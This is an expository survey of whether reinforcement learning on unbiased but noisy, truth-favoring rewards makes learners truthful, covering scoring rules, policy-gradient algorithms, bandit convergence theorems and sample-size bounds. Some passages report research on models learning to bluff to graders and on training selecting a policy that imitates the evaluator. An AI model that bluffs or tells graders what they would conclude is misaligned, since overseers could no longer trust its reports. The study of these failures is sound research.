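# Do learners trained on unbiased but high-variance rewards become truthful?

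## What it means for a reward to favor truth on average

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. When developers train a language model this way, the model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. If true answers earn the highest scores, training should push the model toward true answers.

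Often nobody can score a single answer that cleanly. A forecaster may put the chance of rain at 70%, but it then either rains or doesn't. A designer can still choose rewards so that the truthful forecast gets the most on average, even though much of the reward for any one forecast depends on luck. That alone doesn't establish whether a learner trained by gradient steps on those rewards becomes truthful.

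### Truthful in expectation

Mechanism design studies rules, such as those of auctions, for people who may gain by lying. A rule is called incentive compatible if honesty is each participant's best move. For rules that involve chance, *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) distinguishes two versions of this property. In a universally truthful auction, an honest bid is best even for a bidder who knows how the auction's random choices turned out. In an auction that is truthful in expectation, an honest bid maximizes the bidder's average profit over those random choices, but a bidder who knew how they turned out might well prefer to lie.

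Truthfulness in expectation is a weaker guarantee than universal truthfulness, but it can allow better allocations. Dobzinski and Dughmi describe an auction problem in which a fast mechanism that is truthful in expectation can get as close as the designer likes to the best allocation, while no fast universally truthful mechanism can guarantee more than about half the best value.

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) notes that honesty is the dominant strategy only for agents who maximize expected value and are indifferent to risk. Critics consider this too strong an assumption about people, but a theorem in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) shows that designers can drop the assumption without changing the allocation rule.

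In training, "truthful in expectation" describes the reward, not the learner. A reward is truthful in expectation if the truthful answer scores highest on average, whatever the individual scores are.

### Proper scoring rules and the Brier reward

Statisticians worked out long ago how to design rewards that favor truthful probability forecasts on average. A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster whose best judgment is the distribution Q expects no other forecast to score higher than Q, and strictly proper if the forecaster expects every other forecast to score lower. The two standard examples are the Brier score, which penalizes squared error, and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that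 occurred.

The Brier score is simple enough to work through in full. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let q be the reported probability, and let p be the true one. In the form that *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) uses, the payment is 1 − (y − q)². Its average is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. A report of q therefore loses exactly (q − p)² on average compared with the truth. The spread is just as easy to find. The payment takes one of two values, which differ by 2q − 1, so its variance is (1 − 2q)² · p(1 − p). For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the numbers are these:

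| Report q | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The truthful report has the highest average reward, but only by a small margin. Rounding 0.7 up to 0.8 lowers the average by 0.01 points, while the reward for the truthful report has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Reporting 0.5 guarantees 0.75, so a person who dislikes risk might choose it over the truth. The event happens in seven cases out of ten, and in those cases a forecaster who claimed certainty receives more than one who told the truth. Truthful reporting still has the higher average because claiming certainty loses heavily in the other three cases.

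Gneiting and Raftery prove that under every proper rule, the average reward for truthful reports is a convex function of the true probability p. For the Brier reward, this function is 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/2. If a forecaster always reports some fixed q, the average reward as p varies follows the straight line that touches the curve at q. Because the curve is convex, the line lies below it everywhere else, and the vertical gap is the average reward lost by misreporting. For the logarithmic score, that gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The logarithmic score also has no lower bound, so the penalty for a failed forecast grows without limit as the stated probability approaches certainty.

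Some natural-looking rewards fail the test. Suppose the forecaster's reward is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurs. If p is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of 1.0 earns 0.70, so the reward favors exaggeration. A reward of 1 when the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. Every report above 0.5 earns the same 0.70 on average, so the forecaster can't gain by lying but has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.9.

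### Why designers accept noisy payments

The main reason to score predictions against outcomes instead of true probabilities is that most events happen only once. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a language model to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and scored each stated probability against the result of a real experiment. They point out that scoring against the true probability would have removed the luck but requires good probability estimates before training starts, which may not exist.

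Sometimes the learner gets evidence only about the option it chose. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that routes a message to one department. The outcome reveals whether that department was the right one, but if it was not, nobody learns which would have been. When developers know the right label, they can apply the scoring rule directly, as the developers in that work did, and avoid the variance from sampling answers.

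*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) lists data labeling, peer grading in education and customer feedback as settings where the truth is unavailable or too expensive to establish. A designer with a limited budget can check one answer in ten and multiply the resulting correction by ten. The average payment is then the same as under full checking, but individual payments vary much more.

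Finally, graders can be noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) mentions faulty sensors and human instructors who disagree, and shows how to correct the average reward when the error rates are known. If a grader reverses one verdict in five at random, a reward of 4/3 for each acceptance and −1/3 for each rejection gives right answers an average of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. This random reward is unbiased, meaning that its average for each answer equals the reward the designer intended for that answer. The correction increases the reward's variance, which grows without bound as the grader's verdicts approach coin flips.

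An unbiased reward may not favor truth, because it may be an unbiased measurement of something else, such as how much users like an answer. A biased reward can still favor truth. Without correction, the same grader gives right answers an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The designer did not intend those values, but right answers still score higher.

### How a policy-gradient step uses a payment

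Policy-gradient algorithms treat the model as a policy π that gives each possible answer a to a question some probability π(a). One step goes as follows. The algorithm samples an answer and obtains its reward R. It subtracts a baseline b, roughly the reward to be expected on that question, and the difference is the answer's advantage. It then moves the parameters so as to raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lower that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size. The simplest version, REINFORCE, comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Its update is

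g = (R − b) · ∇ log π(a),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Williams showed that the average of this update lies along the gradient of expected reward. The reason is that π(a) · ∇ log π(a) equals ∇π(a), so averaging r(a) · ∇ log π(a) over sampled answers gives the gradient of the sum of π(a) · r(a), which is the expected reward. The baseline drops out because the probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

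Now add luck. Write the payment as R = r(a) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero for every answer. Then

E[(r(a) + ε − b) · ∇ log π(a)] = E[(r(a) − b) · ∇ log π(a)] + E[E[ε | a] · ∇ log π(a)]

= E[(r(a) − b) · ∇ log π(a)], because E[ε | a] = 0.

The noise has to average zero for each answer separately. A grader that overrates confident falsehoods and underrates hesitant truths by the same amount may have zero average error across all answers, but it will still bias the update toward the falsehoods.

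Suppose a learner is equally likely to report 0.7 or 1.0 for the earlier event with p at 0.7. The algorithm samples each report once, scores both against the same outcome and uses their mean score as the baseline. If the event happens, the report of 1.0 gets an advantage of +0.045 and the truthful report gets −0.045, so the step favors overclaiming. If the event fails, the truthful report gets +0.255. Seven such steps in ten push the learner the wrong way, but the average push is 0.045 toward the truth. That average does not depend on the spread of the rewards, so the learner is risk-neutral in the sense that truthfulness in expectation requires. Spread still matters because a real training run takes a finite number of steps, each based on sampled rewards rather than the exact average.

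The algorithms that developers use on language models differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. They usually sample a group of answers to the same question, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on.

| Algorithm | Advantage of answer i |
|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | rᵢ − V, where V is the prediction of a separately trained value network |
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | rᵢ − mean reward of the other answers in the group |
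| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | (rᵢ − mean reward of the whole group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards |

RLOO's baseline adds no bias because it depends only on the other samples, as *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline so that developers need not train a second network, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the memory this saves among GRPO's advantages. Including the answer's own reward in that average only shrinks the expected advantage by a constant factor, but dividing by the standard deviation biases the update, as Bereket and Leskovec show.

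### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The argument that a model will learn to be truthful because its reward favors truth conflates claims about the grader, the training algorithm and the finished model.

A reward is unbiased if its average for any fixed answer equals the intended reward. This is a property of the grader, and anyone can test it without training a model by sampling the reward for the same answer many times. The training algorithm determines whether the update is also unbiased, meaning that the average step points along the gradient of expected reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can bias the update even when the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule. Even if both the reward and the update are unbiased, the trained model is not guaranteed to be truthful, because following the gradient from its current position may not lead to the truthful answer, or training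 may end too soon.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models under two rewards with the same expected payoff at the start. Some matched runs ended with an honest model under one reward and a bluffing model under the other. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a known source of bias, but they had left it out, so it cannot explain the result.

Game theorists have a parallel distinction. Many rules for eliciting information make truth-telling an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying while the others are honest. Feng and colleagues object that an equilibrium does not explain how independent learners would arrive at it. They define truthful convergence as a separate property: with probability 1, the learners' strategies settle on honest reporting. (Their definition also allows both learners to settle on reversing every report, because without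 outside information no rule can tell the two apart.)

### What "truthful" can mean

A stated probability is truthful if it equals the true chance of the event given the available information. Nobody can check this on a single case, so researchers instead measure calibration, which requires that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Bereket and Leskovec, for example, sort predictions into ten bins and average the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Calibration is a weaker standard than truth, because a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but ignores that day's evidence. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be as sharp, or concentrated, as calibration permits.

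A verdict, such as "this program is correct", is truthful if it matches the facts. A grader can confirm that a program is buggy by finding a test it fails, but passing tests, however many, don't prove that it is correct. A model is bluffing if it labels a buggy program correct and is rewarded because the grader can't tell. Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty on code as the share of buggy programs that the model labels buggy. A model that labeled every program buggy would score 100% on this measure, so they also report how often the model recognizes correct programs.

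Both of these meanings concern what a model states, whereas many writers reserve the word "honest" for the relation between what a model states and what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it reports the value that the system itself considers most probable, so an honest system can be mistaken. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, add that even true statements can be dishonest. In an example they borrow, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She had a date with him the night before, but she replies, correctly, that he has been ill for a fortnight. A reward that scores each statement for accuracy would give her answer full marks.

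Researchers disagree about whether to aim for truthfulness or honesty. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Evans and colleagues argued for truthfulness in 2021 because a system held only to its own beliefs has an incentive to believe whatever it would benefit from saying. A more practical reason to reward truth is that graders can sometimes see the facts but can rarely see a model's beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model believes.

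Rewarding true answers does not guarantee an honest model. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system trained to judge code using an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The system could earn full reward either by reporting whether the code works or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. The two policies give different answers only later, on code whose bugs the engineer would miss. Their theorem is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. Real training methods could favor one policy over the other, and the theorem does not give a probability for either.

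Some direct evidence shows that a model can stop stating a truth that it still represents. In one task, Bottman and Oblomkov asked a model whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, and rewarded it for saying yes without proof. Ten of the resulting models largely stopped saying no. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish problems where the correct answer was yes from those where it was no. Applied unchanged to the ten models, the probe still ranked a random yes-problem above a random no-problem 92–99% of the time. With its original cutoff, however, it labeled 55–98% of the no-problems as yes, just as the models now did. The models had therefore kept the distinction between the two kinds of problem, but not a stored correct verdict. This result comes from one model of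 3 billion parameters on a synthetic task.

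## Convergence theorems for policy gradient with noisy rewards

Chance can move a learner in the wrong direction even when every update is unbiased. Theorists have proved that this cannot continue forever for the simplest policy-gradient learner. Other learners, including some with unbiased updates, can settle permanently on a worse answer.

### The gradient bandit

The theorems concern multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses from the same K actions and sees only the reward for the action it chose. The actions could be K possible answers to one question.

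The learner stores a parameter θ(a) for each answer and samples answer a with probability

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b),

where the sum runs over all the answers. This formula is the softmax. After sampling a and receiving a payment R, the learner makes two changes:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · (1 − π(a)) · R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − η · π(b) · R, for every other answer b.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. This "gradient bandit" is REINFORCE without a baseline. Because of the factor 1 − π(a), rewarding an answer that the learner already strongly favors has very little effect.

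Mei and colleagues (2025) proved in *Small steps no more* that, with any constant learning rate, the learner's probability of giving the answer with the highest average reward tends to 1. The result holds "almost surely", meaning that the probability of a run in which it fails is zero. If the reward is truthful in expectation, that answer is the truthful one.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many answers and that each reward is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that depends only on the answer. It also assumes that rewards stay within a fixed range. The Brier reward always does, but the logarithmic score does only if the learner cannot report probabilities of 0 or 1.

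Finally, the theorem requires that no two answers have the same average reward. The Brier reward can easily violate this condition. For an event with a 70% chance, reports of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same average reward. The researchers believe that the theorem also holds with ties, but they did not prove it.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that when two answers tie for the highest average reward, the average update favors whichever is already more likely, until that answer dominates. For this event, a reward for accuracy alone is the same for every report above 0.5, so a learner would tend to end up always giving one such report, and nothing in the reward would favor 0.7.

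### Why luck cannot win forever

With two answers, one truthful and one not, the proof has three steps.

The first step shows that the learner samples both answers infinitely often. Suppose it sampled the truthful answer only finitely many times. By a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, its chances of giving that answer over the whole of training would add up to a finite number. Once the learner samples only the untruthful answer, every change to either parameter is proportional to the chance of the truthful one, so the parameters would move only a finite distance in total. The softmax would then keep the chance of the truthful answer above some fixed positive number, and the chances would add up to infinity, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to the untruthful answer.

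The second step finds the direction of the average update. Let π be the probability of the truthful answer and Δ the reward gap. On average, each step raises the truthful answer's parameter by

η · π · (1 − π) · Δ

and lowers the other parameter by the same amount. The drift always favors the truth, but it is weak when π is near 0 or 1. Take a learner choosing between reports of 0.7 and 1.0 for the 70% event, where the gap is 0.09. At even odds the drift is 0.0225η per step. If the truthful report has only a 1% chance, the drift is about 25 times weaker.

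The last step compares drift with noise. The noise in each update averages zero, so it partly cancels across updates, and its sum grows only about as fast as the square root of the accumulated drift. The accumulated drift grows without bound because the learner keeps sampling both answers, so it eventually outweighs the noise, however large the variance of the rewards.

With more than two answers, the researchers apply this reasoning repeatedly. Of the answers that the learner samples infinitely often, the worst must earn less than the learner's current average, so that answer's parameter drifts down without limit. The same then applies to the next worst, and so on until only the best is left. A separate argument shows that the learner samples the best answer infinitely often.

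The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence can take. The simulations in *Small steps no more* used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran ten trials of a million steps at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best average reward after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. In those runs, the policy had early on begun choosing a worse action almost every time, after which each step changed it very little. The earlier theorem by Mei, Zhong and colleagues required a learning rate below about 0.00007 on this problem.

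Even with smaller steps, a learner can stall if it starts with a low probability of choosing the best action. Mei, Zhong and colleagues also proved that on some problems it makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to that probability.

### How an unbiased learner locks in a worse answer

Natural policy gradient is an attempt to speed up learning about rare answers. When the learner samples answer a, it makes a single change,

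θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · R / π(a).

Dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the learner samples answer a, so on average each answer's parameter rises by η times that answer's average reward. If the learner could use exact averages, its shortfall would shrink exponentially with the number of steps t, whereas the shortfall of ordinary policy gradient shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

Sampling reverses this ranking. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that when the learner samples its actions and rewards are positive, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of converging to any given action, including the worst. Sampling a fixed number of actions per step instead of one does not prevent this. Their theorem assumes that each action always gives the same reward, so the failure comes entirely from chance in which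 actions the learner samples.

For example, suppose a learner with a learning rate of 1 is initially equally likely to give the truthful report of 0.7, which always earns a reward of 0.79, or the overclaim of 1.0, which always earns 0.70. Suppose also that the first few samples all happen to be overclaims. The table gives the chance that the next report is truthful.

| Overclaims in a row | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
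|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.03% |

Under natural policy gradient, the chance of a truthful report roughly halves with each further overclaim. These chances have a finite sum, so a learner may never sample the truthful report. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that this happens in about one run in three. Under ordinary policy gradient, the chance falls roughly as 1/t, so the sum is infinite and the learner is certain to sample the truthful report eventually.

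Mei, Dai and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure, the committal rate. It is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α when the learner samples the same action a at every step t. Ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, and natural policy gradient has an infinite one. They proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes its parameters also meets it.

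Normalized policy gradient, which divides each update by its own length, also has an infinite committal rate and can lock in. Its failure is weaker evidence about unbiased updates, because dividing one random quantity by another introduces bias. Natural policy gradient has no such bias, so its failure shows that unbiased updates are not enough to prevent lock-in.

The committal rate also implies a trade-off between speed and certainty for algorithms that commit to the best action as readily as to at least one worse action, and that never make the best action less likely by sampling it. Such an algorithm can be certain to reach the best action, or it can have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. Mei, Dai and colleagues suggest that this explains why the results of practical algorithms related to natural policy gradient, such as PPO, vary so much across random seeds. They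 propose training several learners independently and keeping the best. If rewards are noisy, developers would also need enough of them to tell which learner is best.

### What a baseline changes

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can determine which action the learner ends up with, in addition to its textbook role of reducing variance. They ran natural policy gradient on two actions that always gave rewards of 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, so even the worse action had a positive advantage and became more likely each time the learner sampled it. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest.

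To separate this effect from variance, the researchers compared baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value. These give the same variance because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. In a test with three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs reached the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance value, while some runs settled on the second-best action when it was 0.5 below.

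Some runs failed even with the minimum-variance baseline. The researchers proved that on such a problem this baseline can lead the learner to the wrong action, while a higher-variance baseline set between the two highest payments is certain to lead it to the right one. In the reporting example, a baseline of 0.745 would give the truthful report an advantage of +0.045 and the overclaim −0.045, so sampling either one would move the learner toward the truthful report.

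That guarantee depends on fixed rewards. When the event doesn't happen, the truthful report receives only 0.51 under the real Brier reward, well below the baseline, so the learner would move away from the truth. The designer would also need to know the two highest averages in advance.

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, studied a more natural baseline, the learner's current average reward. They proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best action almost surely, even with noisy rewards. The variance of its updates still grows without limit as the learner approaches certainty, so lower variance cannot explain the convergence.

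The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. As the learner becomes more likely to give one answer, its average reward approaches that answer's reward, and the answer's advantage shrinks toward zero. Further samples of the same answer then raise its probability only slightly, and the committal rate falls from infinity to 1. If the learner later samples a better answer, that answer has a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

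The theorem for noisy rewards also requires a learning rate that shrinks during training, and both the rate and the baseline depend on exact average rewards. RLOO and GRPO can only estimate such a baseline.

The guarantee also gives little information about how fast the learner converges. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95. Each individual reward for the best action was either −2.03 or 3.97. The learner began with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best action and took about 8 million steps to move away from it.

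Ordinary policy gradient converges without a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can slow it down. Mei, Zhong and colleagues tested the running average of past rewards as a baseline for learners that rarely sampled the best action at first. The average stayed close to the reward for the action they sampled most, so the best action had only a small advantage when they did sample it. The learners did better with no baseline.

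### Learners that average past payments

Many simple learners track the average reward they have received from each option and choose the option with the highest average, rather than following a gradient. Such a learner can abandon a risky option whose true average is higher, even though it is not averse to risk.

Suppose a learner tries reports of 0.5 and 0.7 once each for an event with a 70% chance, then always uses the one with the higher average reward so far. Under the Brier reward, a report of 0.5 always earns 0.75, while the truthful report earns either 0.91 or 0.51. In 30% of cases, the first truthful report earns 0.51 and the learner switches to 0.5 for good. In another 21%, the first truthful report earns 0.91 but the second earns 0.51, which lowers the average to 0.71, and the learner also switches for good. A random-walk calculation shows that about 69% of learners eventually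 abandon the truthful report.

The bias arises because the learner stops choosing an option that luck has made look too bad, so its average stays too low. If luck makes an option look too good, the learner keeps choosing it and discovers the error. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) credits Denrell and March (2001) with identifying this asymmetry, known as the "hot stove effect", and shows that it persists even if the learner only samples a bad-looking option less often instead of dropping it. Psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

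A learner that applies the softmax to average past rewards, instead of always choosing the option with the highest average, can still keep losing reward at a constant rate if it sharpens its preferences too quickly. Mei, Zhong and colleagues cite a 2017 proof of this by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

A gradient bandit keeps no record that can go out of date, and its probabilities fall slowly enough that it eventually tries every answer again. In a short training run, however, it too may hardly ever return to an answer whose early rewards were low by chance. A more direct remedy is to force the learner to keep trying every answer. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with noisy rewards converges to the best action under any bounded baseline, provided that a separate sampling rule keeps every action likely enough and that the updates are corrected for that rule.

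### How far the theorems reach toward language models

A gradient bandit has a separate parameter for each answer and is trained on the same question infinitely many times. A language model may be trained on a question only a few times, and it uses the same parameters for all its answers, so raising the probability of one answer can raise or lower the probabilities of others.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to a simple form of sharing, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the learner adjusts one weight per feature. Convergence still holds with noisy rewards and any constant learning rate if some weighting of the features ranks the answers in the same order as their average rewards, and if the differences between the answers' features point in compatible directions.

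Without these conditions, the learner can fail even with exact gradients. In one example, four answers have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the learner has two weights. The two best answers depend on the first weight in opposite directions, and the other two depend on the second weight. To move from the answer with reward 8 to the one with reward 9, the learner would have to pass through mixtures with lower average reward, and gradient steps do not move toward those mixtures. From some starting points, it never reaches the best answer at any learning rate. When the researchers swapped the features of the answers with rewards 8 and 7, the learner reached the best answer from every starting point. The theorem also does not cover learners whose features change during training, as a language model's do.

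Language models also have many nearly equivalent answers to choose from. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a case with two good answers, one slightly better than the other, and a number of much worse ones. As the bad answers lose probability, both good ones gain, but noise determines which gains more. By the time the bad answers are gone, the learner may give almost all its probability to the second-best answer.

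Avoiding this requires a learning rate of about the square of the reward gap, whereas with only two answers a rate slightly below the gap is enough. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01, such as that between reporting 0.7 and 0.8, requires a rate of about 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The analysis treats training as continuous, but in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore showed that similarly small steps are enough in ordinary discrete training. These results are consistent with the theorem for arbitrary learning rates because that theorem allows unlimited time.

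Answers with nearly equal rewards can delay learning even without noise. Suppose a model gives the truthful answer with probability 0.2, a near miss with probability 0.4, and a worthless answer with probability 0.4, for rewards of 0.79, 0.78 and 0. The average reward is 0.47. The exact gradient raises the truthful answer's parameter by 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 and the near miss's by 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.124, both times the learning rate. The near miss's parameter rises more because the model gives that answer more often, even though its reward is slightly lower.

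Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that such a delay can be severe. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer a probability of at least one in six, and REINFORCE uses exact gradients. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer first falls close to zero. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall shrinks.

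A KL penalty, the usual way to keep a model close to its starting policy, does not prevent this. The penalty must be weak for the model to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after the best answer has become extremely rare. A strong penalty changes which policy is optimal. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their expected rewards. For a difference of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1, this factor is only 1.1. A model that began by preferring the answer 0.8 to the truthful 0.7 by two to one would still prefer it by about 1.8 to one after perfect training.

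Huang and colleagues found that developers can avoid the delay by repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the current model. Each stage can then use a penalty strong enough to keep the best answer from becoming rare, and the model can still move far from its starting point over successive stages. They proved that versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets learn near-optimal policies, and that the amount of training they need depends on how often the starting model gives the best answer. The proof covers models with fixed features, not full language models.

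*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) covers language models more directly, but it analyzes only average gradients. It considers three outcomes: success, error and a fallback that earns a partial reward. As a model becomes nearly certain to produce one of them, the gradient of its expected reward vanishes, even if that outcome is not the best. Training would therefore do little to make a model that almost always takes the fallback attempt an answer instead. Adding a logarithmic barrier to the training objective keeps the gradient from vanishing.

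The starting model also matters in a theorem from *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026), which analyzes simplified models that write an answer one token at a time and receive a reward for the whole answer. If the starting model already gives the correct answer a reasonable probability, a variant of policy gradient makes that answer nearly certain with close to the fewest reward checks any method could need. Otherwise, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding the individual steps of an answer can avoid that growth.

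## How the reward gap and the variance set the amount of training needed

A convergence theorem applies to reward gaps of both 0.1 and 0.0001, but detecting the smaller gap takes about a million times as many samples. Training runs have a limited number of steps, so whether a learner becomes truthful in practice depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise.

### Telling two answers apart

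Suppose a developer samples n rewards for each of two answers and compares the averages. If single rewards have variance σ² and the true averages differ by Δ, the difference between the sample averages is Δ on average, with a standard deviation of √(2σ²/n). The two quantities are equal when

n = 2σ²/Δ².

Suppose rewards are +1 or −1, with a variance of about 1, and the expected rewards of two answers differ by 0.1. The developer needs 200 samples of each answer, or 400 in all, for the better answer to have the higher average reward in about 84% of comparisons. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed, while halving the variance halves it.

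Better methods can reduce the number of samples needed by a constant factor, but the number still grows as 1/Δ². *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) gives the classical figures for normally distributed rewards when the tester knows the two averages but not which answer has which. To keep the chance of error below δ, a test of fixed size needs on the order of (8σ²/Δ²) · log(1/δ) samples, while a test that stops once the evidence is strong enough needs about (2σ²/Δ²) · log(1/δ). Cutting the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% therefore only doubles the number of samples. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a 2004 lower bound by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that grows as 1/Δ² for any method with a guaranteed error rate.

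### The same rule in gradient steps

Suppose a gradient bandit learns from the same two answers, starting at even odds with a learning rate of 0.1. At those odds, each step moves the better answer's parameter by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, whichever answer the bandit samples. Only 52.5% of steps move it up, so the average movement is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 per step. If the odds stayed even, n steps would add a drift of 0.0025n and random movement of about 0.05√n. These are equal at n = 400, the same number as in the direct comparison.

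If the learner gives the better answer with probability π, the number of steps becomes

n ≈ σ² / (π(1 − π)Δ²).

A learner that gives the better answer only 1% of the time needs about 10,000 steps instead of 400, because few of its samples contain any information about that answer.

The learning rate cancels out of this formula because it multiplies drift and noise equally, but it does determine how far noise moves the learner before drift dominates. Over 400 steps at a rate of 0.1, typical noise can move the learner from 50% to 12% or 88%. At a rate of 0.01, it moves the learner only to about 45% or 55%, so the learner still samples both answers often when drift begins to dominate.

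In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues simulated this problem 10,000 times at each of four learning rates. The table shows the percentage of runs that lost more reward than a learner choosing at random would have.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half the gap) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
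| 0.1 (equal to the gap) | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 (twice the gap) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 (five times the gap) | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Baudry and colleagues proved that the gap is a threshold for the learning rate in problems with two answers and rewards between −1 and 1. At learning rates slightly below the gap, the total reward lost grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At rates above it, the loss on some problems grows as a power of the number of steps. They conjecture that on such problems the average squared probability of the worse answer shrinks as t^(−Δ/η), where t is the number of steps, Δ is the gap and η is the learning rate. The share of failed runs in the simulation follows a similar pattern. With a learning rate of twice the gap, quadrupling the length of training should halve the failures, and it reduced them from 7.6% to 3.6%. With a rate of five times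 the gap, halving them would take 32 times as much training.

A developer who does not know the gap can choose the learning rate from the planned length of the run. For two answers and T steps, Baudry and colleagues recommend √(log T / T), which is about 0.02 for 20,000 steps. The total reward lost is then at most on the order of √(T log T). If the gap is small, however, a learner can lose very little reward while still preferring an untruthful answer.

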